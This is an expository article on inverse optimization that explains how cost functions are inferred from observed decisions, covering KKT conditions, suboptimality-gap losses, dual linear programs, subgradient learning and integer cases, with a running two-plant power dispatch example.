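# Inverse optimization loss functions for learning objectives from observed decisions

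## The problem of inferring an objective from decisions

Inverse optimization is a part of operations research (the mathematics of planning, scheduling and allocation) that infers what a decision maker was trying to achieve from the decisions they made. Ordinary optimization computes the best decision for a given goal and constraints, while inverse optimization starts with the decision and the constraints and looks for a goal under which that decision would have been the best one available. The review *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) mentions routing choices, electricity consumption and medical treatments as typical data, from which an analyst can estimate preferences that nobody wrote down.

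Observed decisions rarely fit a proposed goal exactly, because people make mistakes, measurements are inaccurate and models leave things out. An analyst therefore usually needs a loss function, which measures how badly a goal explains the decisions. Even a perfect fit reveals less about the goal than one might expect, as a small example shows.

### The forward problem and its inverse

*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) gives the example of an experienced delivery driver who picks a route after customers place their orders. The analyst knows which routes are possible and which one the driver took, but not how undesirable the driver finds each stretch of road.

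The orders are the *signal*, written $u$: the visible circumstances that change from one decision to the next. The *forward problem* is the optimization problem that the analyst assumes the driver solves,

$$\min_{x \in X(u)} f_\theta(x,u),$$

where $x$ is a decision, $X(u)$ is the set of decisions that the constraints allow, and $f_\theta$ is a cost. The parameter vector $\theta$ is a list of numbers that picks one cost function out of a family. Each value of $\theta$ gives a *candidate objective*, and $\theta^*$ stands for the true one. An observed decision $\hat x$ fits $\theta$ perfectly if no allowed decision costs less under $\theta$. All the $\theta$ that pass this test make up the *inverse-feasible set* of $\hat x$.

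Now take something smaller than a road network. Two power plants must together supply at least 10 units. Plant 1 can produce at most 6 and plant 2 at most 8. Their unit costs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not negative, and only the operator knows them. The operator's forward problem is

$$\min\ \theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+x_2\ge 10,\quad x_1\le 6,\quad x_2\le 8.$$

With these capacities, plant 1 has to produce at least 2 and plant 2 at least 4, so we don't need a separate constraint to keep output from being negative. The allowed plans form a triangle with corners $(6,4)$, $(2,8)$ and $(6,8)$. A linear cost always reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner, possibly tied with other points, so we only need to compare the corners.

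The analyst sees the plan $(6,4)$. It costs no more than $(2,8)$ when $6\theta_1+4\theta_2\le 2\theta_1+8\theta_2$, which simplifies to $\theta_1\le\theta_2$. It never costs more than $(6,8)$, because extra output cannot lower the total cost. So $(6,4)$ is optimal exactly when $\theta_1\le\theta_2$. The operator ran plant 1 at full capacity, so the analyst can infer only that plant 1 is no more expensive than plant 2. Costs of 3 and 5 fit the plan, and so do costs of 1 and 100.

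### Dual prices and the optimality conditions

Comparing the corners of the feasible region works when there are only three. Realistic problems have far too many, so inverse optimization instead relies on a certificate of optimality that doesn't require listing the alternatives.

Suppose the true costs are 3 and 5, so that $(6,4)$ costs 38. To prove that no plan is cheaper, invent a price $p\ge 0$ for each unit of demand and prices $q_1,q_2\ge 0$ for each unit of capacity, chosen so that $p-q_1=\theta_1$ and $p-q_2=\theta_2$. Then every allowed plan satisfies

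$$\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2 \;=\; p(x_1+x_2)-q_1x_1-q_2x_2 \;\ge\; 10p-6q_1-8q_2,$$

since total output is at least 10 and the plants stay within 6 and 8. Any such prices therefore give a floor under the cost. Finding the prices with the highest floor is the *dual problem*, and its solutions are the *dual prices*. Here $p=5$, $q_1=2$, $q_2=0$ gives $50-12=38$, which matches the cost of the plan and settles the matter. *Strong duality* is the theorem that this always works for a linear program with an optimal solution: the highest floor equals the lowest cost.

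The price $p$ is 5 because an eleventh unit would have to come from plant 2, at a cost of 5. The price $q_1$ is 2 because one more unit of capacity at plant 1 would let the operator move a unit of production there from plant 2 and save 2. More capacity at plant 2 would save nothing, because 4 units of it are already unused.

That last remark is an instance of *complementary slackness*. For the floor to touch the cost, each inequality used above must lose nothing, which means $p(x_1+x_2-10)=0$, $q_1(6-x_1)=0$ and $q_2(8-x_2)=0$. Either a constraint is tight or its price is zero. Together with the other requirements this makes up the four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

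1. Primal feasibility: the plan respects the constraints.
2. Dual feasibility: no price is negative.
3. Stationarity: the prices account for the costs, $\theta_1=p-q_1$ and $\theta_2=p-q_2$.
4. Complementary slackness: price times slack is zero for every constraint.

When the cost is nonlinear, its gradient at the plan replaces $\theta$ in the stationarity condition. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) states that the conditions remain an exact test of optimality as long as the costs and constraints are convex and differentiable and some point satisfies every constraint strictly.

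The test can be run backwards on the plan $(6,4)$. Plant 2 has slack, so $q_2=0$. Stationarity then gives $p=\theta_2$ and $q_1=\theta_2-\theta_1$. Since $q_1$ is a price, it cannot be negative, so $\theta_1\le\theta_2$. This is the same answer as before, obtained without examining any other plan.

### Turning the inverse into a linear program

Solving the KKT conditions in the forward direction is awkward because complementary slackness multiplies two unknowns, a price and a slack. In the inverse direction, the analyst has seen the plan and so knows the slack, which makes the conditions linear in the unknown costs and prices. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) built a general method on this fact.

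Their version of the problem starts from a prior guess at the costs and asks for the smallest change that makes the observed decision optimal. Say the analyst believed that plant 1 costs 7 and plant 2 costs 4. Under those costs the operator should have chosen $(2,8)$, yet the operator chose $(6,4)$. The inverse problem is

$$\min\ |\theta_1-7|+|\theta_2-4| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_1=p-q_1,\quad \theta_2=p,\quad p,q_1\ge 0.$$

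Only the absolute values are nonlinear. A standard way to remove them is to write each change as an increase minus a decrease, both nonnegative, and minimize the sum of all increases and decreases. The inverse of a linear program is then another linear program, which ordinary software can solve.

In the example, the smallest total change is 3, and every pair of equal costs between 4 and 7 achieves it. Ahuja and Orlin also treat the version that minimizes the largest single change, which here has the unique solution $(5.5,\,5.5)$, with each cost moving by 1.5. In both versions, the repaired costs make the observed plan tie with $(2,8)$ rather than beat it. This is fine for an analyst who trusts the prior and wants to change it as little as possible, but it is a poor basis for predicting the operator's next decision.

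The dual of the inverse problem is a local version of the forward problem, in which the operator may shift each plant's output by at most one unit and may not violate any constraint that is already tight. Under the prior costs, the best such shift moves one unit from plant 1 to plant 2 and saves $7-4=3$, which equals the total change the costs needed. Ahuja and Orlin used this correspondence to show that, when all changes count equally, the inverse of a shortest-path, assignment or minimum-cut problem is a problem of the same kind. More generally, under mild conditions, if a problem with linear costs can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows moderately with its size), so can its inverse.

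The field grew out of geophysics and traffic planning. In *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, Burton and Toint (1992) considered road planners who have estimates of travel costs and know some of the routes drivers use. Burton and Toint sought the least-squares change to the estimates that makes those routes shortest, and pointed to the same structure in seismology, where earthquake waves take the fastest path through rock of unknown properties. They knew of no earlier method designed for the problem. Ahuja and Orlin then covered linear programs in general, and others moved on to conic and integer programs, mostly with a single observed decision. In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011) used many optimal or nearly optimal decisions that a decision maker made under different conditions. Chan and colleagues call methods *classical* if they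 require a perfect fit and *data-driven* otherwise.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish two uses of the same equations. In design problems, the analyst chooses $\theta$ to produce a desired behaviour, and any $\theta$ that does so is acceptable. For example, a planner sets road tolls so that selfish drivers take the routes that are best for everyone. In estimation problems, someone else already has a $\theta^*$, and it matters whether the analyst has found it or a different $\theta$ that also fits.

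### Why the objective is never fully identified

Decisions reveal how a decision maker ranks the available options, but many cost functions produce the same ranking. For example, doubling both plants' costs, adding a fixed fee of 100, or squaring the total bill doesn't change which plan is cheapest. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) point out that an observer can't recover the objective itself, because any strictly increasing transformation of it has the same minimizers. At best, the observer can learn the set of optimal decisions for each signal.

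Worse, some objectives fit every possible data set. If $\theta=(0,0)$, every plan costs zero, so every plan is optimal. This *degenerate solution* satisfies $\theta_1\le\theta_2$ and so belongs to the inverse-feasible set, and a computer asked for any $\theta$ that fits may well return it. The usual remedy is a *normalization*, such as requiring that the costs sum to 1 or that $\theta$ have length 1. For linear costs, this loses no generality, because if $\hat x$ is cheapest under $\theta$, it is also cheapest under $\alpha\theta$ for every $\alpha>0$. Each nonzero candidate can therefore be rescaled to meet the condition without changing the decisions it implies.

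A normalization does not rule out every degenerate solution. If the candidate costs include a fixed fee $\theta_3$, then $(0,0,1)$ has length 1 and makes every allowed plan optimal. If the demand rule changes from "at least 10" to "exactly 10", then $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives every allowed plan a cost of 5. The analyst has to check that the candidate costs differ across the allowed decisions, which depends on the constraints as much as on the costs.

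Even if all that holds and the costs sum to 1, the plan $(6,4)$ is consistent with every $\theta_1$ from 0 to $\tfrac12$, half of the possible range. Watching the operator choose $(6,4)$ every day for a year doesn't narrow that range. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this is typical of linear problems. If the feasible set is bounded and the costs come from a continuous distribution, the optimum is, with probability one, a single corner. The costs that make a corner optimal form a full-dimensional cone, and repeated observations of the same decision cannot shrink it.

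Only some new signals help to identify the costs. If demand rises from 10 to 12, the operator moves to $(6,6)$, which again shows only that $\theta_1\le\theta_2$. Suppose instead that a regulator charges a levy of $u$ per unit on plant 1, so that the cost becomes $(\theta_1+u)x_1+\theta_2x_2$. If the operator stays with $(6,4)$ at a levy of 1 and switches to $(2,8)$ at a levy of 3, the gap $\theta_2-\theta_1$ lies between 1 and 3. Because the levy is in known units of money, it also fixes the scale, and no further normalization is necessary. The decisions still don't reveal the level of the costs, because adding 10 to both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ raises the cost of every 10-unit plan by the same amount and changes no choice.

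The same thing happens at a more realistic size. In *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard test grid with 12 generators over 24 hours and tried to recover each generator's running cost and start-up cost from the schedule. Their method returned a probability distribution over costs instead of a single estimate. For running costs, drawn from between 10 and 50 euros per megawatt-hour, the distributions were narrow and the true values fell in likely regions. For start-up costs, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 euros, the distributions stayed close to the initial guess, because the schedule hardly depends on a start-up cost once a unit is running. Knowing the range probably helped with the running costs, since the order of twelve generators within fixed limits already gives a rough value for each.

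### Three sources of misfit

So far we have assumed that the operator always chooses optimally. Suppose the log shows $(6,4)$ on one day and $(2,8)$ on the next, with nothing else changed. Only $\theta_1=\theta_2$ explains both. Now suppose the log also includes one wasteful day at $(6,5)$, when the plants produce 11 units. The demand constraint is no longer tight, so $p=0$, and the KKT conditions give $\theta_2=0$ and $\theta_1\le 0$. Since costs cannot be negative, the only objective that fits all three days perfectly is zero. One such day in a year of records is enough to lose everything the other days revealed about the costs.

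Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such data arise.

*Measurement noise* means that the operator chose well but the decision was recorded inaccurately. If the constraints are right, a log entry of $(6.3,\,3.6)$ must contain this kind of error, since plant 1 cannot produce 6.3 and the total falls short of 10.

*Imperfect choice*, also called bounded rationality, means that the record is correct but the operator either settled for a good-enough plan or failed to carry out the best one exactly.

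A *wrong model* means that the operator chose well by an objective that is missing from the candidate family, a problem that more data will not fix. Perhaps plant 1 wears out faster near full load, so that its cost curves upward and $(5,5)$ was the best plan.

The plan $(5,5)$ alone is compatible with all three explanations, and Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues concede that an observer can mistake imperfect choice for noise. They still think the difference matters because it changes what the analyst should predict. An analyst who attributes the error to the meter wants to remove the noise and predict the underlying decision, but if the operator is imprecise, the analyst should predict the imprecise decision, since that is what will happen tomorrow.

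Assuming that observed decisions are optimal can distort the inferred objective. In the grid study, Pirlet and colleagues compared their method with an inverse-optimization algorithm that assumes a perfectly optimal schedule. The simulated market had random bids and outages. The algorithm attributed their effects to the generators' costs, and its estimates were less accurate than those from Pirlet and colleagues' method.

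### Three kinds of error

An analyst who accepts an imperfect fit also has to decide what should be small. *Parameter error* is the distance between the learned $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, after normalization. *Decision error* is the distance between the decision that the learned objective implies and the one that the true objective implies. *True regret* is the extra cost, measured under $\theta^*$, of acting on the learned objective:

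$$R(\theta,\theta^*) = f_{\theta^*}(x^{\theta},u) - f_{\theta^*}(x^{*},u),$$

where $x^\theta$ is optimal under $\theta$ and $x^*$ under $\theta^*$. The three come apart even with two plants. In the table the costs sum to 1, and both distances are ordinary straight-line distances.

| True costs | Learned costs | Parameter error | Decision error | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
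| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.03 | 5.7 | 0.08 |
| (0.10, 0.90) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.58 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

Neither parameter error nor decision error is a reliable proxy for regret. In the top row, the learned costs are far off but cause no regret, because they rank the plants correctly. In the middle row, the learned costs are almost exact, but they reverse the ranking and send the operator to the opposite corner. This mistake adds little cost because the plants cost almost the same. The bottom row has the same learned costs and the same wrong plan, but forty times the regret.

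Whether the parameters, the decisions or the regret matters most depends on the use. A regulator who wants to know whether a generator overstates its costs needs accurate parameters. A trader forecasting tomorrow's schedule needs accurate decisions, and someone who uses the learned objective to set the dispatch needs low regret. This last use may not require identifying $\theta$ uniquely. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that different objectives can fit the old data and still agree on the optimality gap under new conditions. Where they disagree, it suggests reporting the range of gaps across several objectives that fit.

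Outside a simulation, the analyst can directly check only decision error, by holding out some observed decisions and comparing them with the model's predictions. Any noise or imprecision in the observed decisions also affects the held-out ones. Parameter error and true regret both require $\theta^*$, which is unknown outside a simulation.

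## The suboptimality gap as a loss

One way to score a candidate objective is to assume that it is right and work out how much the decision maker could have saved. This saving is the *suboptimality gap*, the cost of the observed decision under $\theta$ minus the lowest cost achievable under the same $\theta$:

$$\ell_\theta(\hat x,u)=f_\theta(\hat x,u)-\min_{x\in X(u)}f_\theta(x,u).$$

The gap of an allowed decision is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the decision is optimal under $\theta$. Given $N$ observed decisions, the analyst looks for the $\theta$ with the smallest average gap. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proposed this loss for decisions made under changing signals. For linear programs, it equals the *duality gap*, the difference between a decision's objective value and the largest lower bound from the dual problem. Earlier researchers had already minimized the duality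 gap for single decisions.

### Absolute and relative gaps

In the two-plant example, the plan $(2,8)$ costs 46 under unit costs of 3 and 5, while $(6,4)$ costs 38, so $(2,8)$ has a gap of 8. The same plan has a gap of 0.08 under costs of 0.49 and 0.51, and a gap of 3.2 under costs of 0.10 and 0.90. The gap varies because it measures cost under the learner's objective, in the learner's units. Gaps are therefore comparable only between candidates that share a normalization, and a gap of 0.08 does not mean that the operator wasted eight cents. The gap also differs from true regret, which uses the true objective to evaluate the decision that the learned objective implies.

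The *relative gap* removes the units by dividing by the lowest cost:

$$\frac{f_\theta(\hat x,u)}{\min_{x\in X(u)}f_\theta(x,u)}-1.$$

With costs of 3 and 5, the relative gap is 8/38, or 21%, and doubling both costs leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant to the total cost does change it. If the operator also pays a fixed fee of 100, the relative gap falls to 8/138, or 6%, while the absolute gap is still 8. The two gaps also weight days differently when the daily bill varies. A saving of 8 counts equally in the absolute gap whether the day's bill was 38 or 380, but it counts ten times as much in the relative gap when the bill was 38.

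Choosing between the absolute and relative gap can change which preferences are inferred. In an earlier paper on goodness of fit, Chan and colleagues give an example with the constraints $2x_1+5x_2\ge10$, $2x_1-3x_2\ge-6$ and $4\le 2x_1+x_2\le10$, and the observed decision $(2.5,\,3)$. This point is strictly inside the region, so no nonzero linear cost makes it optimal. Their formulas give costs proportional to $(2,-3)$ for the smallest absolute gap and $(-2,-1)$ for the smallest relative gap, so the two fits disagree on whether the decision maker likes or dislikes the first activity.

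Measurement noise causes a separate difficulty because it can make the gap negative. Under costs of 0.4 and 0.6, the impossible log entry $(6.3,\,3.6)$ costs 4.68 and the cheapest allowed plan costs 4.80, so the entry's gap is $-0.12$. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) takes the absolute value of the gap so that the minimization doesn't reward such violations. But costs of about 0.506 and 0.494 bring the entry's absolute gap to exactly zero, and under those costs the best allowed plan is $(2,8)$, even though the entry lies right next to $(6,4)$. Babier and colleagues prove that, for any disallowed decision that satisfies at least one constraint with room to spare, some objective makes the absolute gap zero.

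### Convexity and the dual program

The cost families in common use are linear in $\theta$, even when they are not linear in the decision. They have the form $f_\theta(x,u)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,u)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the decision, such as each plant's output, the square of that output or the number of start-ups. Since subtracting a minimum is the same as taking the maximum of the differences,

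$$\ell_\theta(\hat x,u)=\max_{x\in X(u)}\ \theta\cdot\big(\phi(\hat x,u)-\phi(x,u)\big).$$

For any fixed alternative $x$, the expression after the maximum is linear in $\theta$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. To see this directly, take two candidates $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and the mixture $\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\theta'$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Switching to the alternative $x$ saves, under the mixture, $\lambda$ times the saving under $\theta$ plus $1-\lambda$ times the saving under $\theta'$. Neither saving can exceed the corresponding gap, so the total is at most $\lambda\ell_\theta+(1-\lambda)\ell_{\theta'}$. This holds for every alternative, including the best one, which gives

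$$\ell_{\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\theta'}\le\lambda\ell_\theta+(1-\lambda)\ell_{\theta'}.$$

An average of convex functions is convex, so if the candidates form a convex set, any local minimum of the average gap is a global minimum. This holds without any assumption about the decisions themselves, so $X(u)$ can be a list of delivery routes, for example.

The gap still contains an inner minimization, which duality can remove. Let the forward problem be to minimize $\theta\cdot x$ subject to $Ax\ge b$, where $A$ and $b$ may depend on the signal. By strong duality, the lowest cost equals the maximum of $b\cdot y$ over dual prices $y\ge0$ with $A^\top y=\theta$. The gap subtracts this maximum, and subtracting a maximum is the same as minimizing the difference. The search for prices then merges with the search for $\theta$:

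$$\min_{\theta,\,y_1,\dots,y_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\theta\cdot\hat x_i-b_i\cdot y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_i^\top y_i=\theta,\quad y_i\ge0,\quad \theta\ge0,\quad \textstyle\sum_j\theta_j=1.$$

This is a single linear program for any record of allowed decisions. For the two plants, $y$ consists of the price $p$ of demand and the prices $q_1$ and $q_2$ of capacity. Substituting $\theta_1=p-q_1$ and $\theta_2=p-q_2$ turns the gap of a plan into

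$$p(x_1+x_2-10)+q_1(6-x_1)+q_2(8-x_2).$$

For linear programs, the suboptimality gap is the sum of each constraint's slack times its dual variable, using the feasible dual variables that make this sum smallest. The gap therefore measures the total amount by which a plan violates complementary slackness.

The program grows with the number of distinct signals in the record, because each needs its own set of prices. Decisions made under identical constraints can share one set. This sharing matters in radiation therapy planning, the application that Babier and colleagues study, where the forward problem has on the order of 100,000 variables and as many constraints.

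The program also relies on nonnegative costs, because only then is requiring them to sum to 1 a linear way to exclude zero. When the signs are unknown, the analyst can require the largest cost in absolute value to equal 1. With $n$ costs, this means solving $2n$ linear programs, each fixing one cost at 1 or $-1$. For other norms, the number of programs can grow exponentially. The relative gap allows a different shortcut if all decisions share one forward problem whose lowest total cost is positive. Scaling $\theta$ does not affect the relative gap, so the analyst can set the lowest total cost to 1 and minimize the linear expression $\theta\cdot\hat x-1$.

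### Learning with only a forward solver

The dual program requires the analyst to write out the constraints. A second method treats the forward problem as a black box. Let $x^\theta$ be any decision that is optimal under the current $\theta$. Then

$$g=\phi(\hat x,u)-\phi(x^\theta,u),$$

the features of the observed decision minus those of the predicted one, is a *subgradient* of the gap. A subgradient plays the role of a slope for a convex function with kinks: it defines a straight line that touches the function at $\theta$ and never rises above it. The proof takes one line. For any other candidate $\theta'$, the decision $x^\theta$ is one of the available alternatives, so

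$$\ell_{\theta'}\ \ge\ \theta'\cdot g\ =\ \ell_\theta+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

The learning rule moves $\theta$ a small step against the average subgradient and then back to the nearest point that satisfies the normalization. In effect, this lowers a feature's weight in the minimized objective if the decision maker used more of it than predicted, and raises the weight if they used less.

Suppose a record contains nine plans $(6,4)$ and one plan $(2,8)$, so the average is $(5.6,\,4.4)$, and the costs start at 0.7 and 0.3. The forward solver returns $(2,8)$, so the subgradient is $(3.6,\,-3.6)$. With a step size of 0.05, the costs become 0.52 and 0.48, and after one more step 0.34 and 0.66. Now the solver returns $(6,4)$ and the subgradient is $(-0.4,\,0.4)$, so each step moves the costs back by 0.02. After eight of these steps they reach 0.5 and 0.5, where the two plans tie. Whichever plan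 the solver returns, a step of fixed size moves the costs away again, so step sizes must shrink over time.

Each step calls the forward solver once per distinct signal and otherwise only subtracts and rescales. The analyst does not need the dual prices or the derivative of the optimal decision with respect to $\theta$. In a linear program, that derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the optimal decision jumps. Any route planner or scheduling program can serve as the solver. If it stops early at a slightly suboptimal plan, the computed gap is too small because that plan's objective value is above the minimum.

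### Integer decisions

Many decisions are discrete, such as whether to turn on a generator or send a truck to a customer. The gap remains convex in $\theta$, but integer programs lack a short optimality certificate like the dual prices. Chan and colleagues explain in their review that an exact dual exists, but it replaces the price vector with a function over a grid of possible right-hand sides, so the inverse problem has exponentially many variables and constraints.

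Dropping the whole-unit requirement does not solve the problem. Suppose plant 1 can produce only in blocks of 3 and plant 2 only in blocks of 4. The allowed plans are then $(6,4)$, $(3,8)$ and $(6,8)$, and $(3,8)$ is the cheapest when $4\theta_2\le3\theta_1$. If the operator chooses $(3,8)$, an analyst who ignores the blocks sees 11 units produced for a demand of 10, concludes that the operator wasted a unit, and finds that only zero costs explain the plan perfectly. If the costs must sum to 1, the gap is smallest when they are equal. At equal costs, however, an operator bound by the blocks would choose $(6,4)$. Bodur, Chan and Zhu warn in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* that such approximations can be arbitrarily bad.

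The standard exact method, a cutting-plane algorithm that Wang proposed in 2009, alternates between two problems. The master problem finds the costs closest to a prior guess that satisfy all the comparisons collected so far, and the forward problem finds the cheapest plan $x^j$ under those costs. If $x^j$ is cheaper than the observed plan $\hat x$, the algorithm adds the comparison $\theta\cdot\hat x\le\theta\cdot x^j$ to the master problem and repeats. Suppose the operator chose $(3,8)$ and the analyst's prior costs are 3 and 5. The cheapest plan is then $(6,4)$, which costs 38, while the observed plan costs 49, so the algorithm adds the comparison $4\theta_2\le3\theta_1$. The smallest total change that satisfies it lowers the second cost to 2.25. Both plans now cost 27 and no plan is cheaper, so the algorithm stops.

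With more decisions the algorithm still finishes, but it may need exponentially many comparisons, each of which requires solving a hard problem in full. Bodur and colleagues reduce this work by using the fact that a comparison depends only on the direction from the observed decision to the alternative, so a nearby point gives the same comparison as a distant corner in the same direction. Their algorithm searches a small neighbourhood of the observed decision, called a trust region, where better alternatives are much easier to find. On instances from a standard library of integer programs, it needed less time and fewer comparisons, and it solved the largest inverse problems of this type up to then. The observed decision may not be optimal even if the local search finds nothing better, so a full solve is still necessary to confirm the answer.

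Wang's method requires a perfect fit. For an imperfect record, the same comparisons can bound the gap from below, since $\theta\cdot(\hat x-x^j)$ never exceeds it. The subgradient method also carries over unchanged. Kitaoka (2026), in *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs*, bounds the number of steps it takes, assuming that an unknown $\theta^*$ generated every decision without noise and that the best decision was unique each time. The gap then reaches exactly zero after a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the largest average cost advantage that any candidate can give the observed record over the cheapest alternative record. For two plants and $N$ observations of $(6,4)$, costs of 0 and 1 make a switch to another corner on a single day 4 units more expensive, so $\gamma=4/N$.

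The method terminates after finitely many steps because, until the fit is perfect, it takes the same steps as it would on a slightly different function. This function is the average gap with the observed record itself left out of the comparisons that define it. It equals the average gap wherever that is positive, but its minimum is $-\gamma$ instead of zero. The two functions have the same subgradients as long as the fit is imperfect, so a guarantee that the method comes within $\gamma$ of the lower minimum is also a guarantee that the average gap reaches zero.

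How small $\gamma$ can be depends on the structure of the decisions. For feasible sets with an exchange property (*M-convex* sets, which include the spanning trees of a network), Kitaoka shows that $\gamma$ shrinks no faster than $1/(Nd^2)$ for $d$ features. The number of steps is then at most of order $N^2d^4$, apart from factors for the step size and the scale of the problem. For integer programs in general, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with $d$, and Kitaoka constructs examples in which $\gamma$ is exponentially small. These examples rule out a better bound based on $\gamma$, but a faster algorithm could still exist. Even with a zero gap, a learned objective may predict a different decision from the observed one, because several decisions can tie for optimal. Kitaoka gives bounds of the same order in $\gamma$ on the number of steps until the predicted features match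 the observed ones exactly.

### Nine plans against one

The assumption of a unique best decision fails for the ten-day record used above, in which the operator ran $(6,4)$ on nine days and $(2,8)$ on one, with the same demand and capacities each day. Let the costs sum to 1. If plant 1 is cheaper, the nine $(6,4)$ plans have no gap and the $(2,8)$ plan has a gap of $4(\theta_2-\theta_1)$, so the average gap over the ten days is $0.4(\theta_2-\theta_1)$. If plant 2 is cheaper, the $(2,8)$ plan has no gap and the nine $(6,4)$ plans each have a gap of $4(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, so the average is $3.6(\theta_1-\theta_2)$.

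| Costs $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ | Best plan | Gap of (6,4) | Gap of (2,8) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | (6,4) | 0 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (6,4) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (2,8) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2,8) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.16 |

The average gap reaches its minimum of zero at equal costs. Equal costs explain every plan in the record, but they also explain every other way of producing exactly 10 units, so they give no reason to expect $(6,4)$ tomorrow. The majority affects only how steeply the loss rises on either side of equal costs, which is nine times as steeply in the wrong direction as in the right one. A record with a million plans $(6,4)$ and a single $(2,8)$ therefore has the same minimum.

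A result by Babier and colleagues explains why the count drops out. When the signal never varies, every term in the average gap subtracts the same lowest cost, so the average depends on the record only through the mean plan $\bar x$:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\ell_\theta(\hat x_i)=\theta\cdot\bar x-\min_{x\in X}\theta\cdot x.$$

They prove the same result for the relative gap. In this example, the mean is $(5.6,\,4.4)$, which lies on the edge of the triangle between the two observed corners. A linear cost makes a point between the ends of an edge optimal only if it makes the whole edge optimal. One contrary choice is enough to move the mean off the corner, and the distance it moves doesn't matter.

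In this example, equal costs minimize the average gap for every possible record of allowed plans. As $\theta_1$ rises and $\theta_2$ falls by the same amount, the average gap changes at the rate $\bar x_1-\bar x_2-2$ until the costs are equal, and at the rate $\bar x_1-\bar x_2+6$ after that. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is between $-6$ and 2 in every allowed plan, so the loss cannot rise before the costs are equal or fall afterward. Other costs do equally well only if the operator chose the same one of the two corners every day.

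The paper on goodness of fit by Chan and colleagues proves that, for a single observed decision in a linear program, some row of the constraint matrix, rescaled to meet the normalization, always minimizes the gap. The averaging result extends this theorem to any record of allowed decisions with a fixed signal. In the two-plant problem, the only row without negative entries is $(1,1)$, from the demand constraint. The learned costs thus describe the constraints at least as much as the operator's preferences. They can also jump when the observed decision changes slightly. In the four-constraint example above, moving the decision from $(2.74,\,3)$ to $(2.76,\,3)$ changes the costs with the smallest absolute gap from a multiple of $(2,-3)$ to a multiple of $(-2,-1)$.

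Standard diagnostics do not reveal the problem. Chan and colleagues propose a counterpart to the $R^2$ of regression, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the smallest error to the average error over all constraint rows. The mean of the ten plans has a smallest error of zero, so it gets a perfect score of 1.

Sometimes the analyst wants a compromise. Babier and colleagues treat radiation doses that different machine-learning models predicted for the same patient as if they were decisions by several experts, and fit one objective to all of them. For head-and-neck cancer, the treatment plan computed from this objective balanced the clinical criteria better than the baseline methods did. The differences between those predictions were biases to average out, whereas the nine-to-one split in the operator's record is the main evidence about which plant is cheaper, and the fit discards it.

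### Repairs and what they assume

A *norm constraint*, such as requiring the costs to sum to 1, adds only the assumption that at least one cost is nonzero, plus any restriction it places on signs. The table above already includes such a constraint, and it does not prevent the tie.

*Fixing a known cost* makes the norm constraint unnecessary. Suppose the analyst knows from a fuel contract that plant 2 costs 5 per unit. Then $\theta=(0,5)$ is an informative candidate, and no candidate is the zero vector. The average gap is $0.4(5-\theta_1)$ when plant 1 is cheaper and $3.6(\theta_1-5)$ when it is more expensive, so the best fit is $\theta_1=5$, which makes the unknown cost equal to the known one.

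A known term prevents the tie only if the unknown terms cannot cancel it. For quadratic costs, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of curvature, which gives every candidate a single best decision. With the known term $x_1^2+x_2^2$ added to the operator's linear costs, the smallest average gap is 2.88, reached when the cost for plant 1 is 2.4 below that of plant 2. The fit ranks the plants correctly, but it predicts $(5.6,\,4.4)$ every day, a plan the operator never chose. Adding the term assumes that the operator's costs are actually curved. If they aren't, it replaces an uninformative fit with a definite but wrong prediction.

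A *prior guess* can also hold the costs away from the tie. The review by Chan and colleagues allows for this by adding to the average gap a penalty on the distance from the guess. Suppose the penalty is $\kappa$ for each unit by which the difference $\theta_2-\theta_1$ departs from its prior value. A prior of $(0.3,\,0.7)$, which agrees with the majority of the record, stays unchanged if $\kappa$ is above 0.4. A prior of $(0.7,\,0.3)$, which contradicts the majority, stays unchanged only if $\kappa$ is above 3.6. When $\kappa$ is between these values, the nine-to-one split finally has an effect, because the first prior is kept and the second is not. But the second prior is moved only as far as the tie, so any ranking of the two costs still has to come from the prior.

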